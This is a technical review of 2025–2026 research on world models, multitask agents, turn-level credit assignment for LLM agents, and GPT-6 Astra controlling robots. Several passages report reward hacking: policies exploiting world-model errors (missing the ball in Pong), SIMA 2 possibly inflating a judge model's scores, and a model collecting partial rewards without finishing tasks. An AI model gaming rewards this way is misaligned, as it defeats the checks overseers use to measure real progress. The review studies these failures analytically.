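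Most of the video doesn't need to be labeled with the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all the video but only some of the actions, and measured how closely the models' predictions matched the real game. Actions for only 100 hours gave 85% or 100% of the improvement that all the actions gave, depending on the measure of image similarity. The researchers also trained a version with actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. It still achieved 76–80% of the improvement in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in video without actions.

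This partly answers Fan's point that internet videos of people lack the motor commands a robot needs. A world model could learn how objects behave from the videos, and learn the effects of motor commands from a much smaller set of recordings that include them. But the Minecraft test was easier in one respect, because the player has the same body and controls in every region, while a video of human hands doesn't show what a gripper would do.

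### One world model for hundreds of tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) trains a single agent, Newt, on 200 tasks, whereas Dreamer 4 plays one game. The tasks come from ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots, navigation and arcade games. Newt extends *TD-MPC2*, whose largest agent had 317 million parameters and learned 80 tasks from recordings. Newt learns from recordings too, but it also practises all its tasks in simulators during training.

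Newt pads the states and actions of every task to a common length and uses a mask to mark which numbers are real. A written instruction describes the body, its controls and the task. Newt doesn't predict images. It encodes the state as a vector z and learns to predict three things from z, the action a and the encoded instruction g:

- the next vector, z′ = d(z, a, g)
- the reward, r = R(z, a, g)
- the return to expect from then on, q = Q(z, a, g).

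To choose an action, it searches for a short sequence of actions with a high predicted reward plus a high predicted return after the last action.

Newt was pretrained on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task from 200 agents, each trained on one task. It then practised for 100 million steps, or about 500,000 per task. According to *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Newt scored higher overall than several other multitask agents and 200 imitation policies, one for each task. But the imitation policies had no practice, so this comparison doesn't show that learning the tasks together was better than learning them separately. In three domains, including Atari, Newt often did no better than imitation, probably because the tasks in those domains have less in common.

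The results on 20 unseen tasks provide better evidence. Newt scored 0.19 on them without further training, compared with 0.01 for an untrained network. After 100,000 steps of practice it scored 0.87, while an agent that started from scratch scored 0.48. Pretraining made learning a new task considerably more sample-efficient, not counting the 100 million steps already used and the training of the 200 demonstrators. Newt will probably still need fine-tuning on any new task, according to the description published with the model, which AlphaNeural reposted.

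*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) makes a more direct comparison with single-task training. It compares one world-model agent, ScaleZero, with 26 similar agents, each trained on one Atari game. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median. A few large gains can raise a mean, so sharing a network probably raised scores a lot in some games but lowered them in the typical game. Multi-Game Decision Transformer had a similar problem in 2022, when models trained on one game still did better overall.

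In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a single undivided world model has difficulty with tasks that look and behave very differently, and they build theirs from modules that adapt to the task. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) starts with TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and teaches them ten new ones at once, while trying to preserve the old skills.

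### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Suppose a world model predicts the returns of 1,000 plans that would each actually earn 0.5, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted return, about 0.82, but that plan only has the largest positive error and will still earn 0.5. Reinforcement learning inside a world model repeats this kind of selection many times, so the policy can learn to exploit even a rare error. For example, if the ball in a predicted game of Pong sometimes reappears after a miss, the policy may learn to miss the ball.

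The Pong error is a real one. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found it in a world model with 350 million parameters, which follows the design of Dreamer 4. They trained it on 200 tasks, using an extended version of Newt's benchmark with 427 hours of video. They describe three kinds of error:

- The model misrepresents what it sees. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
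- It ignores the action. The predicted video looks plausible but hardly changes when the researchers swap in actions from other recordings.
- It predicts impossible events, such as the ball's return, as the prediction runs on.

All three are most common in situations that are rare in the training data. The model's own behaviour includes some warning signs. For example, when several predictions from the same frame and action differ a lot, they are more likely to be wrong. Sampling every task equally during training, instead of every frame, reduced the warning signs and made the predicted video more accurate. Before, 20 of the tasks supplied 26% of the frames and another 20 supplied 0.7%.

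Hansen and Wang also used the warning signs to collect new data. They had the agent look for actions whose results the model was likely to get wrong and take them in the real environment, then added the results to the training data. With 50 of these trajectories, the model adapted to an environment it had never been trained on almost as well as it did with data from human players. This is another reason to include interactive decision-making in the definition of a foundation agent. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that the old recordings don't cover, and the surest way to find out what happens in them is to act in the real environment.

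Dreamer 4 can't do this, because it learns only from recordings, so Hafner and colleagues took other precautions. The penalty in phase 3 keeps the policy near behaviour that the recordings cover. They also trained the world model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra examples of success they used for imitation. A world model trained mostly on successful attempts would predict success too often, much as Decision Transformer does when a user asks for the return of a lucky gamble. The network's predictions of the game also can't use the task input, or it might predict a diamond just because the task was to find one.

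Zhu makes the general point that simulated practice can take a policy beyond its demonstrations, but only where the model is accurate. The model's accuracy is least certain away from the training data.

### Why realistic video is not enough

A video generator can produce a convincing film of a robot picking up a cup without any information about the motor commands needed to do it. If its training videos don't record actions, it learns an average over what the people or robots in them tended to do. Zhu notes that some predicted events may be impossible for a given robot, and that several actions may lead to the same picture. An inverse dynamics model can supply the missing commands, as in DreamZero, but it must be trained on recordings that include actions.

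A model that receives actions can still fail in the second way Hansen and Wang describe. If the predicted robot picks up the cup whatever the policy does, every action earns the same reward and the policy learns nothing. Hafner and colleagues tested for related problems by having a person play inside several learned versions of Minecraft. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's world and five in the best of the others, a large version of a model called Oasis. When the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 has only 9.6 seconds of memory, though, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

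Realism isn't always necessary either. Zhu calls a representation control-sufficient if an agent that uses it can do as well as one with the full history. For example, such a representation for Breakout could leave out the background colour. But training a network to predict a compressed representation can fail, because a network that encodes every situation as the same vector will always predict the next vector perfectly. Newt also predicts rewards and returns, which discourages this because it couldn't predict them well from a constant vector.

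### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar and generated worlds

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested whether an agent trained in some virtual worlds could act in others. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, fine-tuned to play three-dimensional games. It takes the screen image as input and outputs text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Games made for people already share these controls, so the agent needed no padding or separate output layers. It learned mainly from recordings of human players, then through reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

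In the games it was trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, which had no Gemini model at its core, and came close to human players. A harder test used two games absent from its game training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 did so in two. On a sample of the tasks, people who had never played the games succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The SIMA Team warns against comparing these results directly with the agent's, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

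Without the game training, Gemini models rarely succeeded at these tasks in 2025. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite a lot of work on the prompts. SIMA 2 probably got its knowledge of what a campfire is from Gemini, but it learned to walk to one by training on actions. That training also made the model worse at other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower in mathematics and nearly 20% lower in science. The SIMA Team describes these losses as modest.

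The SIMA Team write that they want to create "foundation agents", but their agent has features of both categories in Liu and colleagues' 2024 comparison. It has a language model at its core, like an LLM-based agent, and acts in three-dimensional worlds, like a foundation agent. A language model can also simulate the world instead of acting in it. *Foundation Models as World Models* tests both roles in small grid worlds described in text. Language models already made excellent decisions in the simpler worlds, while using them to simulate experience for a reinforcement-learning agent looked more promising for complex worlds with hidden information and chance.

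SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, where the passing score was 50, it initially passed less than a quarter. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players.

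The same scoring model supplied both the training signal and these results, so SIMA 2 could have learned to get higher scores without getting better at the tasks. SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In a separate, more convincing test, an agent that had practised on tasks proposed by Gemini played ASKA with a person giving it instructions. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2.

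The last experiment also replaced the game with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model that generates a realistic scene from a description or an image and updates it as the agent moves. SIMA 2 practised finding things, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, in generated city scenes, and its scores rose on nearly all the tasks. They also rose on most of the test tasks in generated natural scenes, where it had not practised. SIMA Team call this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general-purpose world model.

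Here the tasks, the world and the score all came from learned models. An error in any of them could have taught SIMA 2 something false, and the test might not have revealed it because the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes. Most tasks involved navigating to an object, which depends less on exact physics than picking one up does. A stronger test would compare SIMA 2's performance before and after this practice in a game with fixed rules or on a real robot.

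## 2025–2026: credit assignment over long interactions

Most of the agents described so far avoided the problem of credit assignment. Gato and π0 copied actions already known to work, and Dreamer 4 received a reward for each of 20 stages toward obtaining a diamond. Yet Liu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that foundation agents are better at assigning credit, particularly in tasks with long chains of reasoning, rare rewards or hidden information. By 2025 the problem was hard to avoid because researchers were training LLM-based agents by reinforcement learning on tasks with dozens of turns and a single reward at the end.

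### Memory and credit assignment

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer's ability to connect distant parts of a long history isn't enough for credit assignment. The paper defines a task's memory length as how far back the agent has to look to choose the right action, and its credit assignment length as the number of steps before the best action begins to earn more than the alternatives. If a task lasts 500 steps and has a single reward at the end, its credit assignment length is 500.

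They tested agents in a long corridor that ends in a T-junction, with a prize on one side. A sign shows which side.

- In the passive version, the agent sees the sign at the start and has to remember it until the junction. It loses a little reward immediately whenever it fails to advance, so the credit assignment length is only 1.
- In the active version, the sign is one step behind the starting point. The agent has to step back to read it, and that step makes no difference to its reward until the very end.

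With Q-learning, transformers solved the passive version even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one step at a time and keeps a running memory, began to fail at 250. In the active version, transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths of around 100 steps, but both failed at 250. The transformers had enough memory for this task and reached the junction, so the likely cause of their failure was credit assignment.

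The results were similar in Key-to-Door, where Decision Transformer had done well with the help of return labels that these agents didn't have. Adding layers to the transformer helped up to about 100 steps in the corridor and 120 in Key-to-Door, but not at longer lengths, and four layers were no better than two.

These were small networks trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for large pretrained ones. But it suggests how the 2024 claim could seem true even if it were false. Ni and colleagues found that many benchmarks test memory and credit assignment together, so an agent that only remembers more can appear to assign credit better.

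### One score for a whole attempt

A language model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems writes one answer and immediately gets a reward. Agents take many more steps. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single attempt at a task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, can take 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens.

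A traditional remedy is to train a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return at each point. For an LLM, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, which takes a lot of memory, and it learns slowly when rewards are rare. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It runs several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

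A(i) is the advantage of attempt i. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely.

Every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the task is to find the year a bridge opened, the agent may read three irrelevant pages during the successful attempt, and each of those turns gets 1.73. In another attempt, it may find the right page but misread the date, and the turn that found the page gets −0.58. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

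These errors partly cancel out over many attempts, because useful actions appear more often in successful ones. GRPO can therefore learn long tasks, but poor credit assignment lowers its sample efficiency, because it needs more attempts to separate the useful turns from the rest.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, looks for moments when several attempts were in exactly the same situation:

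1. Run a group of attempts at one task from identical starting states, and compute the GRPO advantage of each.
2. Find every state that occurs more than once, either in different attempts or within one, and collect the actions that the agent took there.
3. For each of these actions, compute the discounted return that followed. Subtract the average for that state and, in some versions, divide by the standard deviation.
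4. Combine this step-level advantage with the advantage of the whole attempt.

The paper's example comes from WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. From the same page of search results, one agent opens the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another agent clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the purchase comes one step after the agent opens the right item. The returns are 0.9 for the first item, 0.73 for the second and 0 for the next page. Subtracting the average gives step-level advantages of 0.36, 0.19 and −0.54. The ranking is correct, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

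The comparison uses attempts already collected for GRPO, so it adds almost no computing time. With Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop.

GiGPO depends on states that repeat exactly. Feng and colleagues point out that many repeats happen because the agent makes useless moves or loops, so a better agent may produce fewer repeated states to compare. If a state occurs only once, its action is compared only with itself, so the step-level advantage is zero. In open-ended search, where two agents rarely write the same query or read the same pages in the same order, GiGPO did worse than GRPO. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that it scored 27.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, while GRPO scored 30.0%.

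### Measuring progress toward a known answer

TRACE, which Tao and colleagues introduced in July 2026, doesn't need repeated states. It credits each turn with the change in an estimated value, as Q-learning does, but it gets the estimate from a language model instead of training a critic:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the model from before training.
2. After each tool call, give the copy the transcript so far and compute the average log-probability, per token, that it assigns to the correct answer. The gap d is minus this number, plus a constant of 0.1.
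3. Set the value of the transcript to V = log(d₀ / d), where d₀ is the gap before the first tool call. V rises as the correct answer becomes easier to predict.
4. Credit each turn with V after the turn minus V before it.

Suppose the value is 0.2 before an agent's first turn, and 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0 after each of its four turns. Each turn's credit is the change in value, so the credits are 0, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the last value and the first, so an agent can't raise its total by adding useless turns. A turn that finds a useful page earns credit even if the attempt ends with the wrong answer.

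Because of the logarithm, halving the gap earns the same credit whatever the gap's size. A drop from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half the remaining uncertainty, while an equal drop from 5.1 to 5.0 removes only about 2%. On BrowseComp-Plus, the logarithmic version scored 35.5%, compared with 32.4% for crediting the plain change in log-probability.

One-step credit can still undervalue turns that prepare for later ones. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes easier to predict only when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example, the first turn gets (0 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.64 × 0.1) / 2.44 = 0.14 instead of 0. Tao and colleagues accept that this gives up the exact protection against useless turns. Looking too far ahead reduced the score to 28.9%, below GRPO's.

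The full method adds this credit to the GRPO advantage and gives the final result some extra weight in the last turns. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 7.2% on BrowseComp-Plus before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from GRPO, and turn-level credit added about six points for each model. The larger model was also more accurate after 160 training steps with TRACE than after 200 with outcome rewards alone. Tao and colleagues ran each comparison only once.

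TRACE needs a short correct answer that the researchers know in advance, so it would be hard to apply to a programming task, where thousands of different patches might work and the probability of any one of them means little.

### Judging turns in hindsight

Another family of methods uses the outcome to reconsider each action. A 2019 method called hindsight credit assignment computes the ratio

ρ = P(action | state, outcome) / P(action | state)

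If an agent picks up a key in 20% of its attempts but in 80% of its successful ones, ρ for success is 4. By Bayes' rule, success is four times as likely when the agent picks up the key as it is on average from that state.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this for language models. An LLM's actions are pieces of text that rarely repeat, so counting them doesn't work. The paper's method, HCAPO, instead adds the successful final state to the prompt and computes the probability the model then assigns to its earlier action. It divides this probability by its average over all the turns in the attempt, multiplies the reward by the result, normalises the product, and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

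On the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised success from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. These results are about as good as GiGPO's, with differences of 0.6 and 1.0 points that are well within the variation between runs. An optional step that spreads credit to neighbouring turns raised the ALFWorld score to 96.9%. HCAPO's agents also learned to finish in fewer steps, about 5.8 on WebShop compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Computing the hindsight probabilities took 8.3% of the training time.

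HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average for the attempt, which is not quite the ratio in the formula. If the model gives an obvious action a probability of 0.95 in hindsight and the average is 0.76, the ratio is 1.25, so the action gets extra credit even if the agent would have taken it anyway. HCAPO also can't pick out the useful turns in a completely failed attempt, because it multiplies every ratio by a reward of zero. *GraphHCA* (2026) proposes a closed-form calculation in place of the extra pass through the model.

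*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) credits each turn according to how much it changes the estimated chance of success. The estimate starts at the group's success rate. After each turn, the method compares the probability the model assigns to its action with and without a written hint about how to do the task, and uses the ratio as evidence to update the estimate. If the chance starts at 25% and each turn triples the odds, it rises to 50%, 75% and 90%. The third turn gets less credit than the first two because success already looked likely.

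This method raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 81.2% with GRPO to 89.1%, and it helped most on longer tasks. Li found that, across six kinds of household task, GRPO's success rate fell by 2.91 percentage points for each extra turn a task needed, while the new method's fell by 0.54. The slopes are rough because they rest on only six kinds of task, but the difference is consistent with GRPO's uniform credit doing more harm in longer attempts.

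These methods provide some support for the 2024 claim. A DQN agent starts without the knowledge that keys open doors, while a pretrained language model already has knowledge that can help identify the important turn. In TRACE, a copy of the model from before training worked almost as well for assigning credit as a copy from after 200 steps (35.6% against 36.1%), so no special training was necessary. But the training algorithm has to be designed to use this knowledge. GRPO starts from the same pretrained models and still gives every turn the same credit.

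### Learning turn scores from good and bad attempts

Xiaoqian Liu, Junge Zhang and Jianbin Jiao, three of the four researchers who made the 2024 claim, later worked on the problem themselves. With other colleagues, they wrote in 2025 that rare rewards make it "extremely challenging to assign credit when training LLM agents". Their method, iStar, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, describe, learns a score for each turn from comparisons between whole attempts:

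1. Run several attempts at a task and pair better ones with worse ones, according to their final rewards.
2. Train a second language model to give the better attempt in each pair a higher probability, relative to the probability that the agent itself gave it.
3. Score each turn as r = β log(p₂ / p₁), where p₂ is the probability of the agent's action under the second model, p₁ is its probability under the agent that took it, and β is a constant.
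4. Normalise these scores across the group and add them to the advantage of the whole attempt.

The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its turns. To score better attempts higher, the second model therefore has to give higher scores to the turns that tend to appear in them. It can apply what it learns to similar turns in other tasks, so the exact state never has to recur. But if two actions always occur together, such as running a search and opening the first result, comparing attempts can't show which one mattered.

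Adding iStar to RLOO, a method much like GRPO, raised success on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5%. In VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%, while GiGPO scored 85.9%, about the same as GRPO's 85.6%. iStar also helped on SOTOPIA, where the agent pursues a private goal in a conversation and no program can check the result. The agent's goal-completion score rose by up to 14% when it talked to a copy of itself and up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored these conversations, so some of the gain could reflect biases in its scoring.

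The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) recommends this approach for tasks where other methods take too much compute, because it needs neither a critic nor repeated runs from intermediate states. The approach still requires training a second language model alongside the agent.

### Comparing the gains

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes EFCA, a method that assigns credit directly from the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" lowers the credit for a turn, while a reply that begins "You pick up" raises it. EFCA also penalises a run of turns without progress. It needs little computation, but someone has to write a list of good and bad phrases that fits the environment, which departs from the common format that foundation agents are supposed to have.

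In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. Their method, Self-Guide, converts each assessment into a reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1. The researchers introduce these rewards only after 40 training steps, when the assessments have become more reliable, and phase them out between steps 70 and 80 so that the agent ends up pursuing the real task.

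The table compares success rates on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each row gives the score for GRPO and then for the newer method, from the same paper:

| Method | Results reported by | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues | 77.6% → 90.8% | 66.1% → 72.8% |
| GiGPO | Huo and colleagues | 83.3% → 94.3% | 75.0% → 78.4% |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
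| AgentOPSD | Li | 81.2% → 89.1% | Not tested |
| iStar with RLOO | Liu and colleagues | Not tested | 80.1% → 86.5% |
| EFCA | Huo and colleagues | 83.3% → 96.0% | 75.0% → 78.9% |
| Self-Guide | Wang and colleagues | 83.6% → 95.3% | 65.6% → 80.5% |

All the methods beat GRPO, which is good evidence that GRPO can be improved on for these benchmarks. But GRPO's score on WebShop ranges from 65.6% to 80.1%, a larger difference than most of the gains. Training settings clearly matter a lot, so the table isn't enough to tell which of the newer methods is best.

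Some of the gains don't come from finer credit assignment. Self-Guide adds up its small rewards over an attempt before computing the advantage, so every turn in the attempt still gets the same advantage. Most of its gain came from having the agent write assessments, before they were used as rewards. This raised ALFWorld success from 83.6% to 92.2%, probably because the assessments helped the agent choose its next action.

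### Whether the gains carry over to new environments

An agent can do well on ALFWorld by learning ALFWorld's particular habits. To find out whether training on long tasks teaches something more general, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks. These involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, and typically took 30 to 40 tool calls. The model first learned from 3,000 good attempts by another model, then by reinforcement learning. In August 2026, they reported its success on other benchmarks:

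| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks from the training collection | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (varied work with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing existing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work in a command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

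The trained model gained 2.8 to 9.6 points on outside benchmarks, compared with 17.5 on unseen tasks from the training collection. The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which shares some of its tools with the training tasks. The improvement in software work is more surprising, because the training collection contained no software engineering. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model had learned general habits, such as checking its work before declaring a task finished. They trained only one model this way, and can't separate the effects of the copied attempts and reinforcement learning.

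The study didn't test turn-level credit, because it rewarded each attempt as a whole. The researchers first tried rewarding partial attempts, but stopped when the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task. Their final reward still gave partial credit, based on how many of a task's requirements the finished work met, because full successes were too rare. Given four attempts per task, the model had fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks at least once.

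Tao and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they trained the same models on the same questions with GRPO and with TRACE, always using a fixed collection of documents. On three open-web benchmarks, one of them in Chinese, TRACE beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger one. Its lead on BrowseComp-Plus had been 5.6 and 6.2 points, so most of the advantage carried over to new sources and another language. However, the agents still had the same kind of task and the same three browser commands. Repeating this comparison on Mehta and colleagues' range of benchmarks would show whether better credit assignment in one kind of work helps in another.

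### Why software suits these methods better than robots

GRPO and the methods built on it need several attempts at the same task, usually from the same starting state. A computer can run eight copies of a shopping site at once and restart them in seconds. When a robot moves a cup, someone has to put it back before the next attempt, and it will never be in exactly the same place. Some mistakes, such as breaking the cup, can't be undone.

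The number of attempts is also a problem. Tao and colleagues used batches of 128 attempts, so 200 training steps would need 25,600 attempts. If each took five minutes, like the longer household tasks given to π0.5, one robot would have to run continuously for 89 days, not counting the time to reset the room.

Robots also lack much of the information that these methods use. Two camera images are almost never identical, so GiGPO would find few repeated states unless it grouped similar ones together. TRACE needs a correct answer in words, and EFCA needs an environment that replies in text. HCAPO, AgentOPSD and iStar need the probability of each action, which a model like π0 doesn't directly provide when it generates movements by flow matching. Robot models that output action tokens do provide these probabilities, so their absence is easier to fix than the need for resets.

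Software isn't always easy to reset either. An agent can't take back a sent email or a real purchase, and live websites change between attempts. Mehta and colleagues excluded 27 of their original 430 tasks because those tasks relied on outside services with usage limits or didn't run the same way every time.

For robots, simulators are the obvious substitute for repeated real-world attempts. A learned world model, such as Dreamer 4's, can restart from any recorded moment, so a robot could try to pick up the same cup hundreds of times in simulation. However, training would also reward any grip that works only because of an error in the model.

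## 2026: language models that control robots directly

Language models first controlled robots indirectly. In early systems they chose from skills that a separate policy had already learned, and in later ones they wrote programs that called a motion planner. Dong and colleagues describe an abrupt change in 2026, when general-purpose models began to issue low-level robot commands themselves. When Anthropic tested leading models on 40 simulated tasks in July, their success rates were still at most 5.5%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, and later that month Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that the model had outscored 40 trained policies on RoboDojo, a public robotics benchmark.

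Astra's result is the most direct test so far of the distinction Liu and colleagues drew in 2024 between LLM-based agents and foundation agents.

### How Astra controlled the robot

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms, such as stacking bowls, folding clothes and inserting a key. Zhang and colleagues set two rules. No trained policy could stand between the language model and the robot, and nobody could fine-tune the model for the evaluation. Each turn then works as follows:

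1. The model receives the instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the current position, rotation and opening of each gripper, and the number of simulation steps left. It can reread all the text from earlier turns, but only the two latest sets of images.
2. It calls one of two tools. One sets targets for up to 14 numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the opening of each gripper. The other gives up.
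3. Conventional software checks the target, plans a path and sends joint commands to the arms 25 times per second. If the arm can't reach the target, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still.
4. The next observation includes the distance between the gripper and its target, and the model chooses again.

The model can make up to 100 such calls per episode. It gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it must estimate distances from the images. In one episode, Astra moved a gripper over the hinge of a pair of scissors, closed the gripper, lifted the scissors a few millimetres to check the grip and then raised them above the required 10 cm.

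Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task, or 2,100 in total. RoboDojo reports a success rate, which counts only completed tasks, and a Score from 0 to 100, which gives partial credit. Both are averages over five groups of tasks. Astra had a success rate of 22.5% and a Score of 29.0. The best public policy, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.3% and a Score of 24.9.

Other language models did much worse with the same interface. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of its 2,100 trials, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9% of its 420. The software that converts targets into joint commands therefore can't by itself explain Astra's result.

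### Good at understanding, poor at precision

Astra's average hides large differences between the groups. The last column shows the highest success rate that any public policy reached in each group:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
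| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-ended tasks as the clearest test of generalisation, because RoboDojo supplies no demonstrations for them. A trained policy has to apply what it learned on other tasks, and almost none of the 40 policies managed this. Astra solved 40% of the episodes in which the robot had to complete an equation, while no public policy solved any.

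On other tasks, the trained policies did much better. Astra built a tower in 2% of its attempts, while the best public policy succeeded in 79%. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next one. In a task based on Mahjong, it could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, while the best public policy succeeded 90% of the time. Astra also had trouble with objects on a moving conveyor belt.

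Some of these failures may come from the interface. A robot that moves to one target at a time can't easily maintain steady contact or react to a moving object, however capable the model is. Without depth measurements, a small error in judging distance may make the robot miss a hole. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these causes from weaknesses in the model.

### Task recipes and demonstrations

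The comparison with the public policies was not quite fair. The language models also received a written recipe for each task, which came from the benchmark's documentation and described the task and how RoboDojo awards partial credit. The public policies had no such text, and Zhang and colleagues took their scores from the leaderboard rather than rerunning the policies. The recipes were not enough for success, since they didn't list any movements and GPT-5.5 failed with the same recipes. But they could account for some of the lead, which was only three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also used a single random seed, and could not rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark.

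Astra succeeded less often when it was shown a demonstration. On 340 combinations of task and layout, it succeeded 22.9% of the time without one. Given one example of the same task in another layout, it succeeded 17.9% of the time when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and 12.9% when it was a description in words. The image examples turned 48 successes into failures and 31 failures into successes. If they had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the harm from images is uncertain. The text examples turned 52 successes into failures and 18 failures into successes, which is very unlikely to be chance. Astra may have copied positions that were right for the example but wrong for the new layout.

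*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with better-prepared examples. On five difficult tasks from another benchmark, Astra succeeded in 64% of trials without a demonstration. Its success rate was 46% with the first and last images of a demonstration, 78% with a written list of steps, and 86% with text, images and recorded movements together. With 50 trials per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance. In one task, a microwave door kept blocking Astra's grasp from above until Astra received recorded movements that approached from another angle.

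Cai and colleagues let Astra study a benchmark's training demonstrations before the test and write its own notes and helper programs. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, this raised its success rate from 71% to 91%. The benefit shrank as the test tasks became less like the demonstrations. So Astra can learn from demonstrations without any change to its weights, but it learns poorly from a single example from another layout. This is narrower than in-context reinforcement learning because the demonstrations already show what works.

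### Correcting its own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra could adjust when something was wrong with its cameras or movements. They took eight layouts of a pick-up task that Astra had solved and disturbed them in several ways:

| Disturbance | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Camera images upside down | 8 |
| Camera images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| One wrist camera only | 3 |
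| Every movement off by a random amount, 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Coordinate axes reversed | 4 |

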